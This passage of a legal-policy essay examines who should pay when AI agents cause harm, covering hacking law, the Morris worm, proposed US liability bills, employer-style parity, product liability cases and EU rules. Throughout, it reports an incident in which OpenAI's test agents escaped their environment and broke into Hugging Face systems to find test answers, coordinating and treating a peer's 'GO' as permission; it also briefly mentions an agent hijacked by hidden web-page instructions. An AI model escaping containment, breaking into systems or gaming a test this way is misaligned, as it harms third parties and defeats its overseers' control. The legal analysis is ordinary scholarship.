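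Congress could remove the difference by making all unauthorised access a crime, whatever the defendant knew. But that would also make criminals of the tester with the wrong address and anyone who logged into the wrong account by mistake, which is a serious drawback for a change meant to reach a few AI companies.

### United States v. Morris

The nearest precedent dates from 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how poor network security was. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using connections that let users of one computer use another without a password, and guessing passwords. On November 2 he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from.

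Morris meant the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. He designed it to check each computer for an existing copy and skip any that had one. But he worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking the presence of a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Copies piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000.

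A jury convicted Morris in 1990. The statute at the time made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby damage information or prevent others from using the machines, if this caused losses of at least $1,000. On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the harm as well as the access. The government would then have had to prove that he meant to put the computers out of use, and he plainly hadn't.

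The federal appeals court in New York rejected Morris's argument and upheld his conviction in 1991. It held that the government had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to cause the harm that followed. Morris also said that he had merely exceeded the access he already had through his accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had not used the flawed programs for anything like their intended purpose, and that he had designed the worm to reach computers on which he had no account. He could have gone to prison for five years, but the trial judge had sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and made him pay the cost of his supervision.

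Congress has since split the damage offence into versions that require different states of mind. The ruling still applies most clearly to the version that does not require any particular state of mind about the damage, which now carries up to a year in prison for a first offence.

The security expert Bruce Schneier has compared the OpenAI case with Morris's. In both, an experiment in computer security got out of hand, and software kept breaking into computers without anyone directing it. Neither Morris nor OpenAI wanted the damage. Morris's case also shows that a court can treat what a program does as the act of the person who launched it, since nobody thought that the worm, rather than Morris, had accessed the computers. A company that deliberately sent an agent into other people's systems could not escape every charge by saying that the agent did more damage than expected.

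But Morris released his worm on purpose and built it to enter other people's computers. His intention to get in was clear, so the appeal was about whether he also had to intend the harm. OpenAI put its agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them out of other people's computers. The question in its case is whether anyone intended the access at all, and *Morris* doesn't help a prosecutor prove that. If Morris had kept the worm on a closed laboratory network and it had escaped through a flaw he didn't know about, the government would have struggled to convict him.

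OpenAI's case is a little closer to the worm case because its laboratory wasn't completely closed. According to Cohen and colleagues, the company had left one link to the outside through third-party software, and the agents escaped through a flaw in that software. Leaving the link open while testing the agents' hacking skill may have been reckless, but it is still very different from launching a worm at the internet from another university's computer to hide its origin.

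Cohen and colleagues argue that an operator could be liable, citing *Morris* and a 2021 ruling that let car owners pursue a CFAA claim against Porsche over a remote software update that caused damage. The Porsche case has the same limitation, because the company deliberately sent the update to the cars, though it may not have expected the damage.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to cover the operators and developers of AI agents. Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but Hawley's own news release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced". The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it when the current term ends on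 January 3, 2027.

The bill would create both criminal and civil liability. It would let state attorneys general bring cases as well as the federal government, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

Accounts of the rule for operators differ on whose recklessness counts and what the operator must know, and the difference could decide a case. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) says an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. An operator nearly always knows that it is running an agent, so knowledge would be easy to prove. The court would then have to decide what it means for an agent to be reckless, which no hacking case has settled. According to 葉, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause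 the damage. That would be almost as hard to prove as intent is now, and OpenAI would probably escape liability. Roll Call describes the planned offence more simply as reckless deployment, which would put the recklessness in the operator's own decision. What OpenAI's staff saw in May would then become central evidence. Morris's appeal similarly depended on which part of the offence a single word about the defendant's state of mind applied to.

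Developers would face a lower threshold for liability. According to Mills, they would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do. "Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be liable without having thought about the risk. A developer could also be liable for an intrusion during somebody else's test. This would treat companies more strictly than people, because a person whose carelessness lets someone else break into a computer doesn't commit a hacking offence.

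Hawley defends the bill by comparing agents with products. He told the hearing that if a company recklessly makes one and it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. According to Roll Call, most Republicans on his subcommittee gave more weight to keeping ahead of China. President Trump has also urged restraint in regulating AI. Bailey told Johnson that laws like the CFAA are supposed to apply to any technology, and that it wasn't clear that rewriting this one for AI agents would help. Even if the bill passed, prosecutors could not use it against OpenAI for what happened in July, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was not a crime at the time.

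## The case for treating an agent's acts as its operator's own

The careful accounting firm would very probably have to repay the florist's £40,000 if a bookkeeper had taken it, but probably not if an AI agent had. Supporters of parity think the firm should pay in both cases.

Under the proposed rule, whatever an agent does in the operator's service counts as done by the operator. A court would ask whether the act would be a legal wrong if a person had done it, regardless of how careful the operator had been. Taking a client's money without permission would be a legal wrong, so the operator would have to pay. But if a household robot injured a child in an accident that no careful person could have avoided, its operator would owe nothing.

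That conduct can be hard to judge. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* uses the term "Fictive Approach" for asking whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. Judges and jurors might struggle with this comparison because agents can do things that people would find very hard. The florist's case is easy because a human bookkeeper could also pay a bill from the wrong account. It is harder to say whether an agent that makes ten thousand payments an hour and gets three wrong has been careless, since no bookkeeper works at that speed.

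The rule also spares courts the difficult question of whether the agent or an employee made a particular choice. Suppose the agent prepares fifty payments, and an employee changes a few and then approves the whole batch without checking which account each one comes from. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that human and AI contributions can become so entangled that nobody can separate them, and that the law should then treat the two as equivalent. They mean this as a practical default and don't claim that software is a person's moral equal. If everything counts as the firm's act, the florist doesn't have to find out whether the agent or the employee picked the account.

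### The florist's loss and the firm's control

One argument for the rule is that the florist loses the same £40,000 whether a bookkeeper or an agent takes it. If compensation exists to repair the loss that a wrongful act causes, the florist should have the same claim in both cases. The florist also had no say in whether the firm used people or software.

The florist has a claim against the bookkeeper's employer because somebody working for the firm did its work badly. The size of the loss alone isn't enough to create a claim, since nobody would owe the florist anything if lightning had destroyed £40,000 worth of stock. Supporters of parity therefore have to show that an agent's work counts as the firm's own in the same way.

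Supporters of this view point to the firm's control. They argue that whoever chooses an activity, profits from it and can stop it should bear the harm it does to others. The accounting firm chose the agent, kept the savings and could have switched it off, so they conclude that the firm should pay.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) develops this into an analogy with employment. Lior describes AI systems as "judgment-proof", a legal term for defendants who cannot pay damages. Many employees could not pay £40,000 either, which is one reason victims sue employers. In both cases the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, pays instead. Lior argues that the principal is the only party the law can usefully push to prevent the harm, because the victim can't take precautions against the agent. The principal can also insure against accidents and decide how much to use the agent.

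Lior borrows an illustration from the law professor Jack Balkin. In Jewish legend, a rabbi makes a golem, a creature of clay that obeys orders. If the golem hurts someone, the rabbi is responsible. Lior also considers comparisons of AI with products, animals, slaves and electronic persons, and argues that under all of them a human in control has to pay because the AI can't.

Lior concedes that choosing an analogy is a policy decision, which similarity alone can't settle. This makes the employer analogy harder to defeat, because a critic has to show that some difference between software and staff should change who pays, not just that differences exist.

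Lior calls the result strict liability. But the analogy with employers doesn't support making operators pay for accidents in which the agent did nothing that would be wrong if an employee did it.

### Replacing staff with software

Another argument is that the law should make firms pay for the same share of harm whether people or software do the work. It assumes that firms compare costs when they choose between the two, and that they ignore harm they don't have to pay for. If firms had to pay for less of the harm when software did the work, some would switch to software even when it was more dangerous.

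Suppose a firm's staff cost £100,000 a year and cause £20,000 of harm in an average year. An agent could do the same work for £90,000 but would cause £40,000 of harm in an average year. The firm pays for all the harm its staff cause but only a quarter of the harm the agent causes, because most of the agent's victims can't prove that the firm was careless.

| | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing the work | £100,000 | £90,000 |
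| Expected harm to others | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | £120,000 | £130,000 |
| Cost to the firm if it pays for a quarter of the agent's harm | £120,000 | £100,000 |
| Cost to the firm under equal liability | £120,000 | £130,000 |

The firm picks the agent and saves £20,000, but the victims bear £30,000 of harm that nobody repays, so everyone together is £10,000 worse off. Under equal liability the agent would cost the firm £130,000, so it would keep its staff.

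The agent is cheaper for the firm whenever the firm pays for less than three quarters of the harm. Firms would still adopt some agents under equal liability. If the agent cost £70,000 to run, its total cost would fall to £110,000, and a firm that paid for all the harm would still switch.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the same argument without numbers in *AI and Liability*, a June 2026 essay. They ask why a company would hire writers, lawyers or doctors if AI were cheaper and also absolved the employer of every mistake. They write that letting companies blame faulty AI would be a "massive handout". They accept that some AI lawyers and doctors may not be profitable if companies have to answer for what the AI does, but they see no reason for the law to accommodate systems that nobody can trust. They offer no evidence that companies have already replaced staff for this reason, so their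 argument is a prediction based on incentives.

Schneier and Sanders would hold whoever deploys the agent liable, but it isn't always obvious who that is. They ask whether Visa will take responsibility when its AI buys something the customer doesn't want. flyingpenguin's *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?* objects that, in that example, the customer deployed the agent.

The numerical example also assumes that courts can't see the firm's figures. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Keeping the staff would cost this firm £10,000 more and prevent £20,000 of harm, so choosing the agent was negligent by Hand's test. If courts applied the test this way, negligence law would give the firm the right incentive without any new rule. In practice, courts usually examine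 how carefully a defendant did something and seldom ask whether it should have used a different kind of worker. Few victims could get the records needed to compare the staff with the agent.

Liability can also affect what companies choose to find out. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, thinks negligence rules are especially bad in this respect, because a company that studies a risk and then deploys its model anyway has created evidence against itself. If the company had to pay whether or not it knew of the risk, ignorance would no longer help it in court. But it would still have a reason to keep quiet about harm that the victims hadn't noticed.

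### "The AI did it" and Moffatt v. Air Canada

Finally, supporters of parity point out that an employer can't escape a claim merely by showing that an employee disobeyed instructions or did something unexpected. They see no justification for letting a company use that excuse for its software.

Some lawmakers and campaigners want laws that bar defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own, as California already has. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill for American states. Defendants in claims under the bill could not argue that the AI acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

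The best-known case about the excuse is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

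Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called that "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes Rivers as saying it should be obvious to Air Canada that it was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

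MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, reads the case as treating the chatbot as if it were the company's agent. The tribunal's reasoning was narrower, because Rivers regarded the chatbot as part of the website and held Air Canada liable for its own negligent misrepresentation. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The decision is good authority against a company that blames its chatbot, but it would not help the florist, whose accountants took every reasonable care. It also came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

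A company that can't blame its AI may argue instead that users shouldn't have relied on it. Google argued in a German court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check its search summaries themselves. Schneier and Sanders report that in June 2026 the court rejected this argument and held Google liable, because the summaries were above all an expression of Google's own business. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), where both are affiliates, they expect the ruling to encourage companies to build more trustworthy systems.

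MacCarthy doesn't find disclaimers persuasive either. He points out that a carmaker could hardly avoid liability by announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and telling drivers not to rely on them. He would make a chatbot's provider liable for any advice that would create liability if a human gave it, and would let the provider use any free-speech defence the human would have. A doctor or lawyer who used a chatbot would answer for the advice as if no AI had been involved.

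### When the claim depends on a state of mind

Google's AI summaries falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and MacIsaac is suing in Ontario. A well-known person bringing a similar claim in the United States would have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is hard to prove when software wrote the sentence and nobody at the company read it first. If a court considered only the state of mind of people at the company, the company could escape liability for a statement that might have cost a newspaper heavy damages.

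Balkin and the law professor Ian Ayres propose a way round this in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that the law should judge AI agents by objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's state of mind. A court could consider whether the conduct was reasonable, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions. In practice, these standards would bind the people and companies that build and use the agents. Ayres and Balkin also think that replacing a human agent with an AI one shouldn't reduce the care anyone owes.

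This only partly supports parity. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin prefer to compare the AI with a defective product, and would expect companies to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. A company that had taken those steps might not have to pay, even where a newspaper might have to pay for a reckless reporter it employed. Under their approach, the AI's lack of a mental state would not defeat a claim, but the florist would get the £40,000 only if the court also stopped asking whether the firm itself had been careful.

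The forum post, written after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face intrusion, goes much further. It proposes that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions "as if the company itself took those actions". Google would be responsible for what the Chinese model Kimi did if Google ran it on its own hardware, and a private person who ran a DeepSeek model would be responsible for what that model did. Where the law requires intention, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The author wants the rule to cover crimes too, which raises separate questions about how to punish a company.

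A court that looked for the AI's own intention would again face the difficulty that objective standards avoid. One OpenAI agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", while another took a fellow agent's "GO" as permission. If they had been employees, the first might have been dishonest and the second merely gullible. The court would have to decide which of about 700 agents' states of mind to treat as OpenAI's.

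### The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act

On November 19, 2026, US Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, a proposed federal law that would make some AI companies answer for what their models do. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

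A discussion draft followed in early December. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Covering unintended actions matters because hacking law gives prosecutors and victims little help with them. If such a rule had applied in July, Hugging Face could have brought a claim against OpenAI without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to break in.

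Unlike parity, the clause makes the developer liable, whereas the employer analogy makes the company the agent was working for liable. These were the same company in OpenAI's case but not in the florist's. The florist's case would therefore lead to a claim against the AI laboratory that trained the model, even though the accounting firm had given the agent access to both accounts. The firm would have less reason to restrict that access if someone else paid for the consequences.

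The draft isn't final, and Beyer has asked for comments. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that another Democrat, Lori Trahan, announced the CLAIM Act in October, a separate proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

### Whether software can be an agent in law

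In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control, such as an estate agent who sells a client's house. Software doesn't meet that definition just because it is called an "agent". The estate agent has to put the client's interests first, and anyone the agent defrauds can sue the agent as well as the client.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 AI conference, argues that software has none of these features. It can't make agreements, own property or lose a licence, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't restrain it. It also can't give one client undivided loyalty, because the developer, the company hosting the model and the user all give it instructions.

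These are good reasons not to trust an AI agent as one would an estate agent, but they mostly concern the relationship between an agent and its client, and the florist is outside that relationship. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself describes protecting outsiders as a major and often overlooked goal of agency law. It gives the example of LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers. LitAI is legally the author's agent, and the paper concludes that the agency should take full responsibility for what its software does.

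An American court has reasoned similarly about hiring software. Older job applicants are suing Workday for age discrimination over software that helps employers screen candidates. In 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday itself was the employers' agent. She warned that distinguishing software from human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law. Baker Botts, a law firm, reports that the court later gave preliminary approval for applicants to bring their claims together. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

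The objection has more force in English law, where an employer's vicarious liability depends on the employee being liable too. But in *Broom v Morgan* (1953), the Court of Appeal made an employer pay even though the victim could not sue the employee. A woman had fallen through a trapdoor that her husband had carelessly left open at the bar where they both worked, and spouses could not sue each other for such accidents at the time.

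The husband had broken a duty of care, though, even if his wife couldn't sue him for it, whereas software owes no duties. The parity rule avoids this problem by treating the conduct as the operator's own, so only the operator has to owe a duty. English courts have generally rejected that way of explaining an employer's liability, and Parliament would probably have to legislate to introduce it for AI agents.

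### Acts outside the job

An employer isn't liable for everything an employee does. In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues because he resented being disciplined. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, since Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta. An operator liable for everything its agent did would therefore bear broader liability than an employer does.

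That is why the parity rule covers only what the agent does "in the operator's service". Supporters still have to say when an agent is acting outside that service. A participant in the TidBITS discussion describes an employee who used the company credit card to buy himself a car, and expects AI agents to cause similar disputes. But an agent has no use for a car, so if it bought one, it would more likely have misunderstood an instruction, and employers often have to pay for employees' misunderstandings.

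An employer can also be liable when an employee does the job in a way it has forbidden. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable after one of its drivers pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had expressly forbidden this, but the driver was competing for passengers on its behalf. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to the test OpenAI had set them, so by the standard of the bus case they were doing their job in a forbidden way.

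Courts would find a hijacked agent harder to classify. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page to make the accounting firm's agent send the florist's money abroad. American courts ask whether an employee meant to serve any purpose of the employer. For an agent, they could ask instead whether the act was a step towards a goal the operator had set. Paying the attacker wasn't, so the operator would owe nothing unless it had been careless in guarding the agent.

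The same test gives an awkward result when an agent does something for no discernible reason. If it deleted the florist's records while paying the restaurant's bills, and nobody could connect the deletion with any task, the operator would escape liability because the agent's behaviour made so little sense. Supporters of parity could drop the limit and make operators liable for such malfunctions too, but they would need a different argument for holding operators to a stricter standard than employers.

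### The dog's owner

A commenter on the forum post objected to the words "as if the company itself took those actions". The commenter argued that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having deliberately bitten the victim. Another commenter made the same point about farm animals, saying that their owner pays for the damage when they wander onto a neighbour's land but isn't guilty of trespassing.

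The post's author replied that an AI agent is much more like an employee than a dog, because a short instruction to an agent can lead to a very wide range of results. A tractor sent to plant seeds, by contrast, won't break into the neighbour's shed to steal some. This is a fair description of what agents can do, but it doesn't answer the objection. Having to repay money that an employee stole doesn't mean the employer is treated as having committed the theft.

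The objection is therefore a good reason not to blame the operator, but only a weak reason not to make it pay. The arguments about the florist's loss, the firm's control and the cost of replacing staff don't depend on treating the accountants as if they took the money themselves. Supporters of parity could replace "counts as done by the operator" with "the operator must pay for it" and keep almost everything they want for the florist. The forum post's author would lose more, since a criminal conviction depends on treating the act as the company's own.

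## The case that software is a tool and its operator answers only for its own fault

Defenders of fault-based liability think the careful accountants should owe the florist nothing. An employer pays for a delivery driver's careless accident because the driver broke a duty to the person they hit. Software owes nobody a duty, so when an agent empties the wrong account, it commits no wrong for the firm to answer for. A court can still examine whether people at the firm were careless in testing the agent, giving it access, supervising it or responding to warnings, but these accountants took care with all of those.

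The view is most attractive when the operator is an ordinary person. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. If the law treated the man as the agent's employer, he might have to compensate that person. Under a fault-based rule, he would owe nothing unless he had reason to expect the hacking, and the question would become whether the developer should have prevented it.

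People normally pay only for harm that is their own fault. A careful cyclist who swerves to avoid a child and scratches a parked car doesn't have to pay for the damage. If operators had to pay for every loss their agents caused, the law would treat them worse than it treats people. The parity rule avoids this by excusing an agent that behaves as well as a careful person would. But defenders of fault-based liability can reply that the rule compares the operator with the wrong person. In their view, an accountant who uses an agent is like one who uses a spreadsheet, and an accountant isn't liable for a hidden bug that reasonable checks would have missed. This comparison gets weaker as agents make more of the decisions, because a spreadsheet can get the florist's balance wrong but can't decide to spend the money.

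American courts will probably apply a fault standard to AI developers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under today's law, judges who regard the technology as good for society probably won't hold its developers strictly liable. Victims would then have to prove that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. But Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

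Hacking law is a poor alternative, according to Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with long experience of hacking cases. In his view, an agent is not a person and is unlike a company's employee, so a victim would probably fail to show that the model "intended" to break in (凤凰网科技, *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？*, 2026, a Chinese report on interviews by the news site TechCrunch). Negligence and product liability fit these facts better because neither requires intent.

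Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, also thinks accountability will depend on what companies knew and what guardrails they had. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), he compares a careless AI company to a tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage. The comparison is awkward for the fault-based view, because in England and most American states a tiger's keeper has to pay for the harm the tiger does even if the cage was securely locked.

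### Agents as ordinary products

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch makes the most developed argument for relying on existing law. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticises "technological exceptionalism", the belief that a new technology needs new legal rules because it is so different from earlier ones, and argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products and that liability law should be adjusted rather than replaced.

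The argument is that liability gives both developers and users a reason to be careful. A company deciding whether to pay for another safety measure compares its cost with the claims it would prevent. Developers choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, so they can usually reduce the risk most cheaply, and they can spread the cost through their prices. But users should answer for risks they understood. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient solely on the basis of GPT-5's analysis of the symptoms. Holding only the developer liable would give the doctor little reason to be careful.

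This division of responsibility works only if developers warn users about the risks. Suppose the developer of the accounting agent had told customers that the agent might draw on any account it could reach. Accountants who read that and still gave it access to both accounts would look careless. If the developer knew about the problem and kept quiet, it would be at fault for failing to warn them. Herbosch accepts that users can't fully understand some systems, such as driverless cars, and would leave responsibility for those with the developer.

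Herbosch would make an exception to the fault rule by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which developers would be strictly liable. American product liability distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A single bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is liable however good the factory was. A car model with a badly placed fuel tank has a design defect, because every car has the same problem. Most AI errors come from training, so they are matters of design, where a court usually considers whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Herbosch's exception is large because training shapes almost everything a model does.

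The longer article also limits the argument to existing and foreseeable systems, which it describes as able to perform only specific, targeted tasks. Herbosch says the law may need to focus more on the agent's own behaviour as AI advances. This limit matters more now than when the essay appeared in December 2025, because seven months later OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

### Product or service: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

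A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the company acted carelessly. In product liability the victim can show that the product was defective instead, which is often easier, but the defendant must have supplied a product. American courts long treated software as a service or as information, though McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a shift towards treating it as a product.

In the leading AI case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had talked for months with chatbots on Character.AI, the company's app for conversations with invented characters. The defendants argued that product liability could not apply because the app was a service.

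In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. These complaints were about design, even though the conversations may have done the harm. The judge relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after it had allegedly distracted a driver and caused a crash.

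The negligence claim survived too, because Character Technologies had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution would protect.

At this stage, a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and considers whether they would support a claim. Nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).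 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several similar suits at the same time, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

The case ended without a trial, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the reasoning they developed in lawsuits over social media addiction, but Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give claimants false hope.

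*Garcia*'s distinction between an app's design and its ideas should be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. When an agent pays the restaurant's suppliers with the florist's money, the payment causes the harm, not any idea the agent expressed.

OpenAI still disputes that its software is a product. In February 2026 a Californian judge grouped several lawsuits as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the name doesn't decide the issue. In its filings in those cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to The National Law Review. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product.

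In April 2026 another federal judge refused to throw out a suit that blames ChatGPT for a murder-suicide. The dispute was over whether a parallel state-court case should end the federal one, not over whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Legislators could decide whether chatbots are products. A New Jersey bill would treat them as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

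### How to prove a defective design

A victim who persuades the court that software is a product still has to prove a defect. In most American states, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and the victim usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided or reduced the harm. This test is close to asking whether the maker was careful, so product liability for a bad design is less strict than is commonly thought. Some states also consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

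AI makes this harder. An engineer can often trace an ordinary software failure to a faulty line of code, but The National Law Review points out that a language model's output isn't directly linked to any specific programming. Often nobody knows exactly why a model made a choice.

The victim may not need to know why the model chose the florist's account, however, because the alternative design can be outside the model. The developer of the accounting agent could have made it ask a person before it used one client's money to pay another's bills. Even without that explanation, a court could decide whether this precaution was practical and would have stopped the payment. OpenAI has produced similar evidence, finding that its agents attacked infrastructure far less often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product.

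California also puts part of the burden of proof on the maker. Since a 1978 decision about a forklift-like loader that injured its driver, a victim who shows that a product's design caused the injury wins unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Financial loss and contract terms

The florist has a further problem, because the £40,000 is a purely financial loss. English and American courts are generally reluctant to compensate such losses unless they result from an injury or damage to the victim's property. In an English case from 1973, workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The steelworks recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 of profit it lost on four more batches that it could not process before the power returned. Judges worry that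 if they compensated such losses, one careless act could lead to claims from everyone who lost business as a result.

An exception applies to defendants who have taken responsibility for the victim's financial affairs, as accountants do for their clients. The florist could therefore sue the accounting firm for negligence, but probably not the developer, with which the florist has had no dealings. In the invented case the firm was careful, but it is probably the only company the florist could sue, even if the developer was careless.

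The position of hacking victims is less clear, since much of their loss may be the cost of investigating the intrusion. In 2018 Pennsylvania's supreme court let employees of a medical centre sue it over a data theft even though their losses were only financial. The court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data it had collected from them, but OpenAI had no comparable relationship with Hugging Face.

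If the firm compensated the florist anyway, it might try to recover the money from the developer. Contracts for business software commonly limit the supplier's liability, sometimes to the fees the customer has paid over the past year. Under such a limit, if the firm had paid £6,000 in fees, it could recover at most £6,000 of the £40,000. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, and a business can't exclude liability for causing death or injury through negligence. The developer's terms don't bind the florist, who never agreed to them, but this helps only if the florist has a claim against the developer.

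### The EU's two directives

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles that software is a product under European Union law. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones.

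A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Suppose the Law Commission's household robot injured an infant in Belgium. If the parents presented a plausible claim, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume the robot was defective.

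The court would also presume a defect if the robot had obviously malfunctioned in normal use or had failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity made the case excessively difficult to prove, the court would presume a defect once the parents showed that one was likely. The manufacturer could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only individuals can claim.

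| Harm | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
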